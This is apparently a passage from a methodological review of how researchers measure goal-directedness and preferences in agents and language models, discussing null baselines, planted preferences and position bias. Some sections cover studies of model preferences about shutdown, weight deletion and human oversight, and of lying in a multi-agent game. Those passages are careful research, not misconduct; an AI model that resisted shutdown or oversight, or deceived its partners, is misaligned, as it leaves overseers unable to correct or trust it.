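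The score also depends on the choice of outcomes. If the utility function can reward the actions themselves, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over outcomes such as the agent's position. For the same reason, they think scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little.

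### Random actions, random habits and random goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use a different null. They consider policies that fix one action for each state, and draw a whole policy at random from all the possible ones. They compare this with drawing a reward for every state or transition at random and then taking a policy that is optimal, or nearly optimal, for those rewards. A policy's goal-directedness is

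G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random policies).

For example, in a world with three rooms, an agent can stay where it is or go to either of the other two, and its utility depends only on the room it enters. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fixed policies. An agent with a favourite room goes there from every room, so only three of the 27 are ever optimal. Each of these has probability 1/3 under random rewards and 1/27 under random policies, which gives G = 9. The other 24 have G = 0.

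The table compares three agents that someone could reasonably describe as having no particular preference. The MEG scores are averages for one move from a randomly chosen room, calculated from the exact policies.

| What is random | Agents that eventually stay in one room for good | MEG for "wants room A" | MEG after searching over utilities for rooms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each action | 0% | 0 | 0 |
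| The whole policy | 63% | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| The goal | 100% | 0.64 | 1.10 |

All three kinds of agent spend a third of their time in room A on average, so that average alone can't distinguish the baselines. But most agents with random fixed policies end up staying in one room, because they always make the same move from a given room. Searching over utility functions doubles their average MEG. For example, 18 of the 27 policies lead to one room from two starting points and to another room from the third. A utility function that strongly favours the first room and mildly favours the second predicts these moves fairly well and gives a score of 0.46. Only the six policies that lead to a different room from each starting point score zero.

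Repeated observations are also much weaker evidence against a null of random policies than against a null of random actions. If an agent goes to A once from each room, both nulls give this a probability of 1/27. Ten more repetitions would be very unlikely under random actions, but a fixed policy would repeat the same moves anyway, so the probability under random policies stays at 1/27. Similarly, the simulated bats caused false positives because they tended to stay with whichever partner they already had.

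Random goals are the right baseline when the researcher accepts that agents have goals and wants to know whether they share one. Suppose ten separately trained agents each make 20 moves among three rooms, and six of them spend every move in room A while the other four never enter it. If we treat all 200 moves as independent, room A's 60% share is eight standard errors above the expected third. But if each agent's favourite room is drawn at random, six or more agents would favour A 7.7% of the time.

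### Testing the random-reward comparison

In larger environments, Xu and Rivera cannot list every policy, so they train a classifier to predict which sampler produced a policy. If the samplers are equally likely beforehand and the classifier gives probability p to the random-reward sampler, then G = p/(1 − p). In the three rooms, a perfect classifier would give the policy "always go to A" a probability of 0.9, so G is again 0.9/0.1 = 9.

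The first test used random environments with ten states and four actions, where the agent could always choose to stay put. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach from the ones it visited. Optimal policies stayed put less often and could reach more states.

The comparison failed in environments with less structure. Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 reward functions and found that no optimal policy came up more than three times. If these environments also had ten states and four actions, there were about a million possible policies, and drawing policies uniformly would give a similar result. In such environments, behaviour provides almost no evidence of whether an agent has a goal, however good the classifier is.

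Xu and Rivera then tested the classifier in Taxi, a standard environment in which an agent picks up and delivers a passenger. They damaged trained policies by changing 70 to 80 of the actions, which made the taxi get stuck in loops, but the goal-directedness ratings hardly changed. The ratings also hardly changed when they swapped actions throughout a policy but kept the "stay" actions in the same places. When they replaced some of the "stay" actions with moves, the ratings went up. The classifier had apparently learned to measure how often a policy stays put, which was a useful clue in training but is a poor definition of a goal. Xu and Rivera describe these tests as inconclusive and put them in an appendix, but the damaged policies are some of the most informative agents in the paper because they show that a classifier can separate its two training groups almost perfectly and still give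 false positives for a third kind of agent.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) proposed another null earlier, in *Agents and Devices*. They use Bayes' rule to compare an agent, described by the function it optimises, with a *device*, described by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. The result depends heavily on the prior probabilities of different devices. "Always go to A" is a very short rule. If shorter rules have higher prior probability, a device explains this behaviour much better than a randomly drawn policy does, and the evidence for a goal shrinks.

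### Whether there is a goal to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a mouse in a maze without cheese, where every strategy is equally good and searching for cheese looks the same as wandering. In another, every path leads into a black hole, so a mouse that wants to reach the hole behaves like one that doesn't care. MEG is zero when the agent cannot affect the outcome, but MacDermott and colleagues agree that a lack of evidence for a goal does not show that the agent lacks one. A recovery test on these mazes would have power equal to its false-positive rate.

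Their other objection concerns how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or any food. The longer goal region in CliffWorld is an example, since the planted goal was any of four squares and the search found a narrower one.

I think they are right that a score depends on the chosen goals and the chosen null, and that researchers should state both. But this does not make the scores arbitrary. An experimenter can still build agents that differ in a known way and check whether a particular score separates them, as the damaged taxis show. (Whether behaviour alone can ever separate goals from planning ability is a harder problem, which a later section takes up.)

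### Language models that stack blocks

A low MEG score can mean that an agent doesn't care about the goal or that it isn't good at reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance).

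Random performance is how well an agent does when it chooses actions uniformly at random. To estimate performance at full ability, the researchers test the model on each part of a task separately, then simulate how well it would do if it performed each part as well in the whole task as it did separately. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy height measurements that it can repeat as often as it likes.

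Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16 cm, and the model could reach 17 cm with full use of its abilities. Its score is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. If the baseline were a lazy agent that measures each block once and reaches 15.8 cm, the score would fall to 0.2/1.2 = 0.17. The choice of baseline can considerably change any score between 0 and 1, though a model that scores 1 does so under either baseline.

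Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, all since superseded. Most did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which is some evidence that their scores reflect a stable property.

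They came closest to planting a preference when they told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Its performance rose with the first instruction and fell with the second. This shows that the measure moves in the right direction, but nobody knows how much motivation either instruction adds or removes. The method also assumes that models try harder on the separate parts of a task than on the whole. A model that was equally careless on both would score 1. Testing a simulated agent that takes half as many measurements as it should in every task would show how badly the score can mislead.

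### A useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model, in grid worlds. The model saw the whole map as text and had to walk to a goal square. In one version, the map had a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key.

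The null for that second figure is about one half on an open grid, because every step takes the agent either closer to the key or further from it, and random mistakes would head towards the key about half the time. The exact share depends on the walls and on where the key is relative to the goal.

Arghal and colleagues used a better control in another version, which had two equally short paths to the goal and the key on one of them. They also ran the model on the same map without the key. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. If there were about 100 independent runs and the model otherwise had no preference between the paths, a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time. But the model might favour one side of the map even without a key. The runs without the key could settle this, but the published table doesn't include how often the model took the same path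 in them. It does include success rates of 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it, a difference small enough to be noise with 100 runs of each.

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the language model's mistakes were consistent with pursuing the goal. They trained a small network to read the positions of the agent and the goal from the model's internal activity, then checked whether its wrong moves would have been right on this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of them would have been. They conclude that many failures come from an imprecise internal representation of the map and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

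This analysis needs a null baseline. On an open grid, a goal in a random position makes any move correct about half the time. The 88.4% they found on maps with few walls is well above that, but the average of 57.9% is hard to interpret without a baseline for each kind of map. They also found that the decoded maps explained more of the model's moves with three, five or ten candidate positions instead of one. If a move counts as correct when it suits any of the candidates, adding candidates would raise the score of a randomly moving agent too. Scoring random moves against the same decoded maps would show how much of the improvement comes from the extra candidates.

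## Language models told what to value in social dilemmas

Unlike a simulated fox, whose preferences an experimenter can write in directly, a language model already has leanings from its training. The easiest way to give it a particular preference is to describe that preference in a prompt. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", as in the last section, improved its performance, but nobody had specified how strong the effect should be. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) assigned numbers to the wording of its prompts.

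The researchers wrote 24 prompts about what an agent cares about and gave each to three language models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B). Of these prompts, 23 have a numerical target, and the other describes an agent that cares about none of the outcomes. A separate control condition has no instructions about preferences. The models played three *social dilemmas*, games in which the players' individual interests can conflict with their common interest, and the researchers estimated the models' preferences from their choices.

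### What the prompts describe

By the end of a game, the agent has X tokens, its partner has Y tokens, and the environment has an outcome E in units of its own. The agent's utility is

U = (1/10) { m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + gE }, where m + |q| + g = 1.

The weight on money is m, and a is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's payoff. A self-interested agent has a = 0, and one that cares only about its partner's payoff has a = 1. The weight on inequality, q, is positive for an agent that dislikes a gap between the payoffs and negative for one that likes it. The weight on the environment is g. The formula divides by 10 because each player receives ten tokens per round.

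If m and g are both 1/2 and a = 0, the agent would give up one token for one unit of environmental benefit. The targets put all the weight on one outcome or split it equally between two or three. Each target that gives money any weight has versions with a = 0, 1/2 and 1.

The prompts contain none of these numbers. The agent that splits its weight between its own payoff and the environment is prompted to choose the option that "best balances" the two.

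### From values to choices

Two agents with the same values can still choose differently, so Abels and colleagues estimate five more parameters along with the weights.

| Parameter | What it allows for |
| --- | --- |
| Precision, β | How closely choices follow utility, as for the slot-machine learner |
| Discounting, δ | Gains in later rounds count for less |
| Short planning, ω | On a share ω of choices, the agent considers only the current round |
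| Repetition, b | The agent favours its previous action, or avoids it if b is negative |
| Lapses, ε | On a share ε of choices, the agent picks uniformly among the 11 actions |

The probability of action x is

P(x) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω) p_full(x) + ω p_one(x)] + ε/11.

Both p_full and p_one give each action x a probability proportional to exp(βQ(x)), with b added to the exponent if x is the previous action. Q(x) is the expected utility of x, calculated over the current and later rounds in p_full and over only the current round in p_one.

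In the *public goods game*, each player decides how many of ten tokens to contribute. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. A self-interested agent playing a single round loses 0.4 tokens for each token it contributes, so it should contribute none. With a precision of 20, each extra token contributed multiplies the probability of an action by exp(−0.8), or 0.45, and the agent contributes nothing 55% of the time.

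Now suppose there are two rounds and the partner will copy the agent's first contribution in the second. Giving ten tokens in the first round costs the agent 4 and earns it 8 in the next. A self-interested agent that plans ahead gives ten tokens and then none. An agent that considers only the current round, or discounts the second round by more than half, gives none in either. An analyst who assumed that the agent considered only the current round would interpret the ten-token contribution as concern for its partner.

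Each partner is a simple program, and the prompt tells the language model which rule its partner follows. The analysis uses the same rule, so the researchers do not have to guess what the model expects its partner to do.

### Partners who do well by coincidence

The null baseline for testing whether an agent cares about its partner's payoff is an agent with a = 0 in the same game. That agent can still benefit its partner. In the *collective-risk dilemma*, players risk losing some of the tokens they kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold. Suppose there is one round, the threshold is 10, the partner gives 5, and the agent cares only about money.

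| If the players miss the threshold | Expected payoffs if the agent gives 0 | Payoffs if the agent gives 5 | Self-interested agent | Agent that weighs both payoffs equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% chance of losing everything they kept | Agent 1, partner 0.5 | Agent 5, partner 5 | Gives 5 | Gives 5 |
| 90% chance of losing half | Agent 5.5, partner 2.75 | Agent 5, partner 5 | Gives 0 | Gives 5 |

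Only the second case distinguishes the two agents. In the first, the self-interested agent raises its partner's expected payoff tenfold to save its own tokens. An analyst who expected indifferent agents to contribute nothing would therefore report that every self-interested agent that chose well cared about its partner.

In the third game, the *common-pool resource dilemma*, players extract from a shared stock, and each unit of effort earns less as total effort rises. For example, an agent that spends x of its ten tokens on extraction might earn 10 + 0.2x(18 − total effort), while its partner spends 4. A self-interested agent would spend 7, because spending more would reduce its own earnings. Its partner would then get 15.6 tokens, compared with 13.2 if the agent had spent all ten. An agent that weighed the two payoffs equally would spend 5. Spending less than ten is therefore not enough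 to show that an agent cares about its partner's payoff, and the analysis has to distinguish agents that spend 7 from agents that spend 5.

In the control condition, Abels and colleagues estimated *a* to be close to zero for all three models in every game. Muse and Qwen left their partners with low payoffs in the public goods game, but partners did better in the other two games, where protecting one's own payoff can also protect the partner's.

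To separate the motives, the researchers drew 500 scenarios per game, varying the number of rounds from one to five, the starting gap between the players, the returns, the environmental stakes and the partner's rule. Under each prompt, each model played 100 of the scenarios ten times and the other 400 once, which makes 1,400 plays of each game, or about 4,200 choices if the different lengths were equally common.

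Even that many choices cannot reveal every difference. In a one-round public goods game, an agent that cares only about money should contribute when a is above a threshold, which is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8) = 1/3 with the returns above. The highest threshold for any returns in the study is 0.64, so two agents with a at 0.65 and 1 would make the same choices in all of these one-round games if they chose perfectly. Only their mistakes, or games in which other motives matter, could distinguish them.

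### How much of the target came back

Abels and colleagues also gave the same models 15 direct elicitation tasks under the same prompts. For example, the model divides tokens with a passive recipient, or chooses between tokens and a benefit to the environment. These tasks have no later rounds, so the analysis needs only the weights, precision and lapses.

The correlation between targets and estimates was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the resource game and 0.83 in direct elicitation. These figures pool the three language models and all four kinds of preference.

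| Preference | Target | Average estimate in games | Average estimate in direct elicitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inequality, q | −1 | −0.988 | −0.967 |
| | −0.5 | −0.270 | −0.338 |
| | 1 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| Partner's share, a | 0 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| | 1 | 0.929 | 0.958 |
| Money, m | 0 | 0.085 | 0.016 |
| | 1/3 | 0.471 | 0.293 |
| | 1/2 | 0.484 | 0.346 |
| | 1 | 0.984 | 0.626 |
| Environment, g | 0 | 0.029 | 0.209 |
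| | 1 | 0.762 | 0.945 |

In the games, the estimates were very close to most of the extreme targets but not to the intermediate ones. The estimated weight for a liking for inequality was about half the planted weight, and the estimates for money were nearly the same whether the target was 1/3 or 1/2. A later section covers how to correct such compression. Each row averages over profiles that differ in other ways, so particular profiles may be easier to tell apart than the averages suggest.

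The last row also averages over very different games. The analysis estimated a planted, exclusive concern for the environment at 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.879 in the public goods game and only 0.423 in the resource game. The overall correlation in the resource game was 0.87, which obscures that the analysis recovered less than half of this preference.

### Whether the prompt or the analysis failed

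The prompt has to change what the model chooses, and the analysis has to infer the planted preference from those choices. Comparing the target preferences with the estimates tests both steps at once.

The first step could fail because the prompts leave room for interpretation. In the utility function, equal weights on money and the environment mean that one token is worth one environmental unit. A model asked to balance the two might instead treat the largest possible gain in money as equal to the largest possible environmental gain. If the environmental range is twice the range of earnings, as in some scenarios, such a model has a g of 1/3. If it is half as large, g is 2/3. This is a reasonable reading of the prompt, but neither value matches the target of 1/2. Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each profile, so their results cannot show how much the estimates depend on the wording.

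A language model might also misread the profiles that combine self-interest with a liking for inequality. Suppose an agent with m = 1/2, q = −1/2 and a = 0 plays the public goods game with the same returns as before. If it starts 30 tokens ahead, contributing would narrow the gap, so it should give nothing. If it starts 30 tokens behind, each token it gives costs it 0.4 and widens the gap by 1.2, for a net gain of 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 before dividing by ten. Under the formula, it should therefore give everything to a partner who is already richer. A language model might interpret a liking for larger differences as a reason to get ahead, and give nothing in either case. Its estimated liking for inequality would then be weaker than the one it was assigned. With q at the recovered −0.270 and the remaining weight on its own payoff, the net gain per token when it starts behind shrinks to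 0.03, which makes the agent almost indifferent. This explanation is speculative, but researchers could check it by comparing games in which the model starts ahead with games in which it starts behind.

The models' own preferences may also still affect the estimates when a prompt tells them what to value. In the control condition, direct elicitation gave high environmental weights for all three models and split the weight on money about equally between the two players. In the games, the environmental weights were lower and nearly all the weight on money went to the agent. The estimates under the prompts often miss their targets in the direction of these control estimates. Direct elicitation gave some environmental weight where the target was zero, and the resource game, where the control estimates of g were close to zero, gave too little. But the same analysis produced both the control and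 the prompted estimates, so a bias in the analysis could cause the same pattern.

The resource game gives some reason to doubt the analysis. If the stock is 5 and the partner extracts 5, the resource collapses whatever the agent does. A model that values only the environment then has no reason to prefer any action, but if it takes the most profitable one, the analysis counts that choice as evidence that the model values money.

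Abels and colleagues tested whether the departures from the targets were systematic by predicting choices in scenarios they had left out of the fit. They compared the full model with one that fixed the weights at their targets and re-estimated only the other five parameters. The full model predicted better on all six measures in every game, so chance alone doesn't explain the departures.

However, better prediction doesn't show that the estimated weights are right. An analysis that left out the fox's den found a false fivefold preference for forest. That false preference would also predict new steps from the same kind of place better than the true weight would, because it compensates for the missing den. The weights on money and the environment could likewise be compensating for an influence missing from the games.

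A comparison across games is a stricter test, because an error specific to one game should not make its estimates match those from another. Estimates from one game generally matched the estimates from another about as closely as the targets did, and for inequality they usually matched more closely. Some departures from the targets therefore recur across games, as they would if a language model interpreted a prompt in its own consistent way. But all three analyses use the same utility function, choice rule and prior assumptions, so they could also share an error.

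Abels and colleagues then used all the parameters from one game to predict choices in another. In most comparisons, these predictions were at least as accurate as predictions that assumed an agent with the target weights that almost never makes a mistake. Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma best predicted choices in the other two games. This test somewhat favours the transferred parameters, because they include the model's planning habits and error rate as well as its weights. Combining the target weights with the transferred habits would show how much the preferences contribute, but the study makes that kind of comparison only within a game.

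A recovery test could separate the two steps by using programs that follow the choice rule exactly, with q = −0.5, in the same 500 scenarios. An estimate near −0.5 would mean that the compression came from how the language models responded to the prompts, while an estimate near −0.27 would mean that it came from the analysis. Neither the paper nor its supporting information reports such a test.

### The profile with no preferences

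The 24th prompt states that none of the four considerations gives the model a reason to prefer one option over another. Abels and colleagues print it in full, but neither the main text nor the supporting information discusses how the models responded to it. They left it out of every analysis that needs a target, because m, |q| and g must add up to one and an agent with no preferences would have zero for each.

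The model fixes the total of the weights at one because the choice rule multiplies utility by precision. Without this constraint, doubling all the weights and halving the precision would leave every probability unchanged, so choices couldn't determine the two separately. The constraint also prevents the weights from all being zero, so the model describes every agent as valuing something. It can represent an agent that picks uniformly at random only through zero precision or a lapse rate of one.

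In that case the choices contain no information about the weights, so the estimates reflect only the prior assumptions. The medians would be about 0.29 for money, 0.29 for the environment, 0 for inequality and 0.5 for the partner's share. A reader who looked only at those numbers would mistake them for evidence that the agent cares moderately about the environment and equally about both players. The mistake would be clear from the 95% intervals, which would run from 0.01 to 0.84 for both money and the environment.

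The 24th prompt doesn't say how an indifferent agent should choose, so a language model that follows it might also choose in some other way. One that always contributes zero would look perfectly self-interested in a one-round public goods game. The repetition parameter wouldn't help, since it has no effect on the first choice. Models that always answered "Option 1" caused the same problem in Seror's study of moral views.

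An alternative is to estimate the product of precision and each weight directly. An agent without preferences then has a value of zero on every scale, and the values work like the log weights on the doors. For example, with a precision of 20 and g = 1/2, one environmental unit adds 20 × 0.5/10 = 1 to an option's log weight, so the agent is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to choose it as an otherwise equal option.

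The existing data may include a partial test. In some scenarios the environmental stakes are zero, so a model told to care only about the environment has no reason to prefer any action. Its choices there would show what a language model does when its instructions leave it indifferent. For now, the false-positive rate of the analysis is unknown.

### Planting preferences by training

Researchers can also plant a preference by *fine-tuning*, further training that changes the model's parameters. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a prompt's effect lasts only while the prompt is present. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose between two investments as if its utility were the expected return minus a risk-aversion coefficient times the expected squared return. The training adjusted the model's internal scores for the two investments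 until the gap between them matched the formula, so the planted preference had an exact size.

| Planted risk aversion | Estimate on new choices | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

The errors are 13% and 1.3%, much smaller than the compression in the games. Buchanan and Foster state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the estimates miss the targets by about 4.3 and 3.5 of their reported standard errors. The differences hardly matter in practice, although they are too large to be sampling noise. The test was also easy, because the training and the estimator used the same utility function. It shows that the estimator can recover a preference of the form it assumes, which is the check missing from the social dilemmas.

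Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) show in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* why it helps to measure the two steps separately. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with randomly drawn weights on five features of a product, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. They then estimated the model's weights from its choices and separately asked it to report them.

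| Stage of training | Correlation between planted weights and choices | Correlation between choices and self-reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier stage, the planted preferences already determined most of the model's choices, but its self-reports hardly reflected them. A researcher who checked only the self-reports against the planted weights would have concluded that the training had failed. Because the weights were random, knowledge of what people usually want couldn't have made the self-reports accurate.

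### Rule-based agents in the same game

Agents with known preferences can also serve as a reference for language models whose preferences nobody set. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents build up industrial and military capacity, may attack their neighbours, and all lose if they exhaust a shared biosphere. The agents are gpt-5-mini in some runs and simple programs in others. The programs have fixed tendencies to produce and attack, which are drawn at random for each run and shared by all 20 agents.

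For each version of the language-model prompt, Bhandary and colleagues found the 1% of rule-based runs whose resource levels and attack rates were closest to those of the language models. Those runs reproduced the overall trends and clustered around particular levels of aggressiveness, risk aversion and opportunism. But they did not reproduce how the language models' behaviour changed between prompts. For example, letting the language models announce their next attack reduced the share of runs that ended in extinction from 40% to 7%, but the rule-based programs cannot make announcements or respond to them.

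Any behaviour has a closest 1%, even behaviour that no fixed tendency produced, so the match is weak evidence that the language models have the programs' preferences. The researchers could test the method by treating some rule-based runs as unknown and checking whether matching them against the rest recovers their true tendencies, but they report no such test. The programs are also not a null baseline, because their tendencies were drawn at random and not set to zero. To find out whether gpt-5-mini attacks more than an agent indifferent to attacking, the researchers would need to define what such an agent does in this game and run it too.

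## Null distributions in studies of language-model preferences

When researchers study the preferences a language model already has, they have no targets to compare their estimates with, so their conclusions depend heavily on the null distribution. Recent studies use nulls that test quite different claims.

### One set of outcomes, five kinds of prompt

Published studies disagree about whether language models have coherent preferences about matters such as being shut down. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, points out that no two of these studies used the same outcomes, models and prompts, so readers cannot tell what causes the disagreement. Hung kept the outcomes and models fixed and varied only the *instrument*, the prompt format used to elicit a preference.

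The 15 outcomes included shutdown, deletion of the model's weights, loss of memory between conversations, human oversight and repetitive work. The study tested eight models on every outcome using five instruments, with five repeats, for a total of 11,400 scored calls.

| Instrument | What the model does | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forced choice | Picks one of two described states | Utility fitted to the choices |
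| Ramp in numbers | Collects points that come with a cost, rated in numbers | Level of cost at which it stops |
| Ramp in words | Does the same with the cost described in words | Level of cost at which it stops |
| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome is worth another | Logarithm of the rate |
| Self-prediction | Predicts a choice it is about to make | Utility fitted to the predictions |

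Hung standardised the scores for each model on each instrument and split their variance into parts. Differences between the models' rankings that stay the same on every instrument contribute 0.0279. Differences that appear only with particular instruments contribute 0.1963. The share of model-specific variance that depends on the instrument is therefore

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 87.6%.

This figure leaves out any ranking the models share. For the shared ranking, the published components are 0.1883 for the part that is stable across instruments and 0.3124 for the part that isn't, so the same calculation gives 62%. Even that may understate the disagreement, because some instruments are near-duplicates. Forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and the two ramps at 0.86. But forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the ramp in numbers and at −0.29 with the ramp in words.

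### Synthetic models with preferences but no instrument effect

To interpret the 87.6%, Hung generated 200 synthetic studies of the same size. Each synthetic model had one planted set of utilities, which determined its answers on all five instruments. The true instrument share was therefore zero, but the estimates averaged 27.8%, with a 95th percentile of 36.5% and a maximum of 44.2%.

Hung attributes this to the unequal precision of the instruments. Each forced-choice score uses 30 comparisons, while a ramp has only five levels. Rounding is one way the coarser scale could create a false instrument effect. If one model would stop at a cost of 2.1 and another at 2.9, both might stop at level 3 on the ramp, although forced choice could still separate them. Repeating the ramp wouldn't reveal the difference, because both would stop at level 3 every time. The analysis would then count the discrepancy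 between the ramp and forced choice as an instrument effect rather than noise.

These instruments produce a share close to 30% even when they all measure the same preferences, so an analyst who took zero as the null would find an instrument effect in nearly every study, including studies without one. The observed 87.6% is far above all 200 synthetic values, but subtracting the floor from it would not give the true share, because the floor depends on the planted utilities. If the synthetic models had differed less from each other, the same rounding errors would probably have made up a larger share.

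The result does not depend on any single instrument or model. The share was between 81.3% and 93.4% when Hung removed one instrument at a time, and between 78.4% and 92.5% when Hung removed one model at a time. It was 77.7% without four outcomes that the ramp in words could not grade by intensity. Hung compares all these values with the 36.5% floor, but also warns that this floor does not apply to designs of a different size. Each reduced dataset therefore needs its own floor, though the gap is wide enough that using separate floors would probably not change the conclusion.

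These figures include only five of the eight models, because the calculation needs a score in every cell. Hermes 3 was left out because it often reached the limit on response length and gave usable answers to only 37.1% of calls. Claude Opus 4.8 was left out because it refused 18.4% of calls and answered zero to every scored exchange-rate question, and Llama 3.1 70B because it also had missing scores. The figures do include Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it answered zero to 96% of the exchange-rate questions. Standardising stretches its few nonzero answers until its scores vary as much as a full set, which could exaggerate the instrument effect. This can't explain most of the result, since the share stays above 81% without the exchange-rate instrument.

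The synthetic models have planted preferences, but Hung uses them only to find the floor for the instrument share. Hung does not report how accurately the analysis recovers the planted utilities, how that accuracy depends on their strength, or what the analysis returns for models with no preferences.

Models without preferences could also produce a share near 100%. Each model might have its own habits on each instrument, such as picking the longer description in forced choice or stopping at a particular phrase on the ramp. These habits would give stable scores that differ between models, but they would not carry over from one instrument to another.

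The published variances allow a rough test of this possibility. By an F-test, if nothing carried over, there would be a 1.6% chance of a stable component at least as large as the one Hung found, so the five models probably differ in some consistent way. But the F-test treats the instruments as independent, and some are near-duplicates, so the evidence is weaker than a 1.6% chance would normally be.

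The estimate of consistent differences between models was zero for four outcomes: weight deletion, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation, and memory. Hung notes that this does not show indifference. The test is also weak because it includes only five models. Even if the models differed as much on weight deletion as they appear to on human oversight, the outcome with the most dependable scores, the estimate would be zero or below in about 27% of studies. This figure assumes normally distributed effects and the large instrument effects that Hung found for weight deletion.

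### What counts as no preference

Three other studies from July and August 2026 set a baseline for choice itself. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the ones they chose. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) looked for the influence of models' preferences where users would not want it. Buchanan and Foster, who planted risk aversion by fine-tuning, also measured how much models favour an option because of its position.

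| Study | What the model could choose | What counted as no preference | Test on known preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hung | Outcomes for itself | Not defined, since the null removes only the instrument effect | Synthetic models, for the instrument share only |
| Wang and colleagues | Questions and work tasks | Even odds after allowing for position | None in the main text |
| Betley and colleagues | Activities, estimates, answers to grade | Equal rates under random choice or shuffled labels | None among the main results |
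| Buchanan and Foster | Investments | No gap between options after averaging over both orders | Two fine-tuned models, without error rates |

### Position bias

A language model may pick an option because of where it appears in a list. This *position bias* can look like a preference, just as the extra doors to room A did in the first section. Buchanan and Foster measured this bias with 170 menus that offered the same portfolio twice. On average, Qwen 3 14B put more than 99.9% of its probability on one of the two labels.

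They also showed the other menus in both orders. Suppose the first position adds 1.4 to an option's log weight, and the model prefers X to Y by 0.5. The first option then leads by 1.9 when it is X and by 0.9 when it is Y. Half the difference between these leads is the preference, 0.5, and half their sum is the position bias, 1.4.

Across seven models, Buchanan and Foster counted how often a model picked the same position in both orders. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened on 14% of menus with a trade-off between the two, and on 42% of menus where the portfolios had equal estimated utility. Position therefore decides many close choices but no easy ones. (A chooser that tossed a coin would also pick the same position twice half the time. Buchanan and Foster read these models' internal scores directly, which rules out sampling noise, but a study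 that sampled answers could not use this rate as a measure of position bias.)

The bias also varies between menus. For Qwen 3 8B, it averaged 0.30 in favour of the first option on the main set of menus and 0.97 against it on a random set. Showing each menu in both orders removes that menu's own bias. Wang and colleagues instead fit one position term for each model, which cannot account for differences between menus. They also randomise the order of the options, so any remaining bias mostly adds noise rather than favouring particular tasks.

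The fine-tuned models are a limited test of the correction for position, because Buchanan and Foster also trained them to ignore position. An earlier version of one model still chose the first option 57% of the time, and its estimated risk aversion matched the planted 0.0001 to four decimal places. This is encouraging, but several of the untrained models have much stronger position biases.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

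In one experiment, Wang and colleagues had each model choose which of two questions to answer, using 900 pairs from ten categories. They report the results on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 200-point lead means winning 76% of the time. A model's most and least preferred categories were typically over 600 points apart.

Neither random choice nor a bias toward the first option comes close to explaining the results. By my calculation, a model that chose at random in every pair would have a gap of about 75 points, because chance alone would put some categories ahead. A model that picked the first option 76% of the time, and had no other tendency, would have a gap of about 90.

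Their measure of preference strength for individual questions, the average distance of the fitted choice probabilities from 0.5, needs a similar baseline. A model that chose at random would score roughly 0.15, not zero, because each question appears in only nine pairs.

Wang and colleagues also count cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. A model that chooses at random has cycles in a quarter of all triples, and so does a model that chooses only by position when the order of the options is randomised.

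Wang and colleagues found fewer cycles in more capable models. For the questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67, or −0.60 without the most position-biased models. For work tasks, the correlation without those models was only −0.25 (p = 0.42). They prefer the figures for all models because inconsistent choices are incoherent whatever their cause. That is reasonable in a study of coherence, but a test for preferences should include position bias in its null distribution.

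Random choice is too weak a null for Wang and colleagues' most striking finding, that models prefer "leisure" questions. They produced these questions by letting models write freely, then using a language model to write questions that would prompt similar text. The other 180 questions came from Quora users. The study also found that models prefer well-written questions, so a model that chose only by writing quality might appear to prefer leisure. Rewriting the Quora questions with the same language model would help separate a preference for leisure from a preference for good writing.

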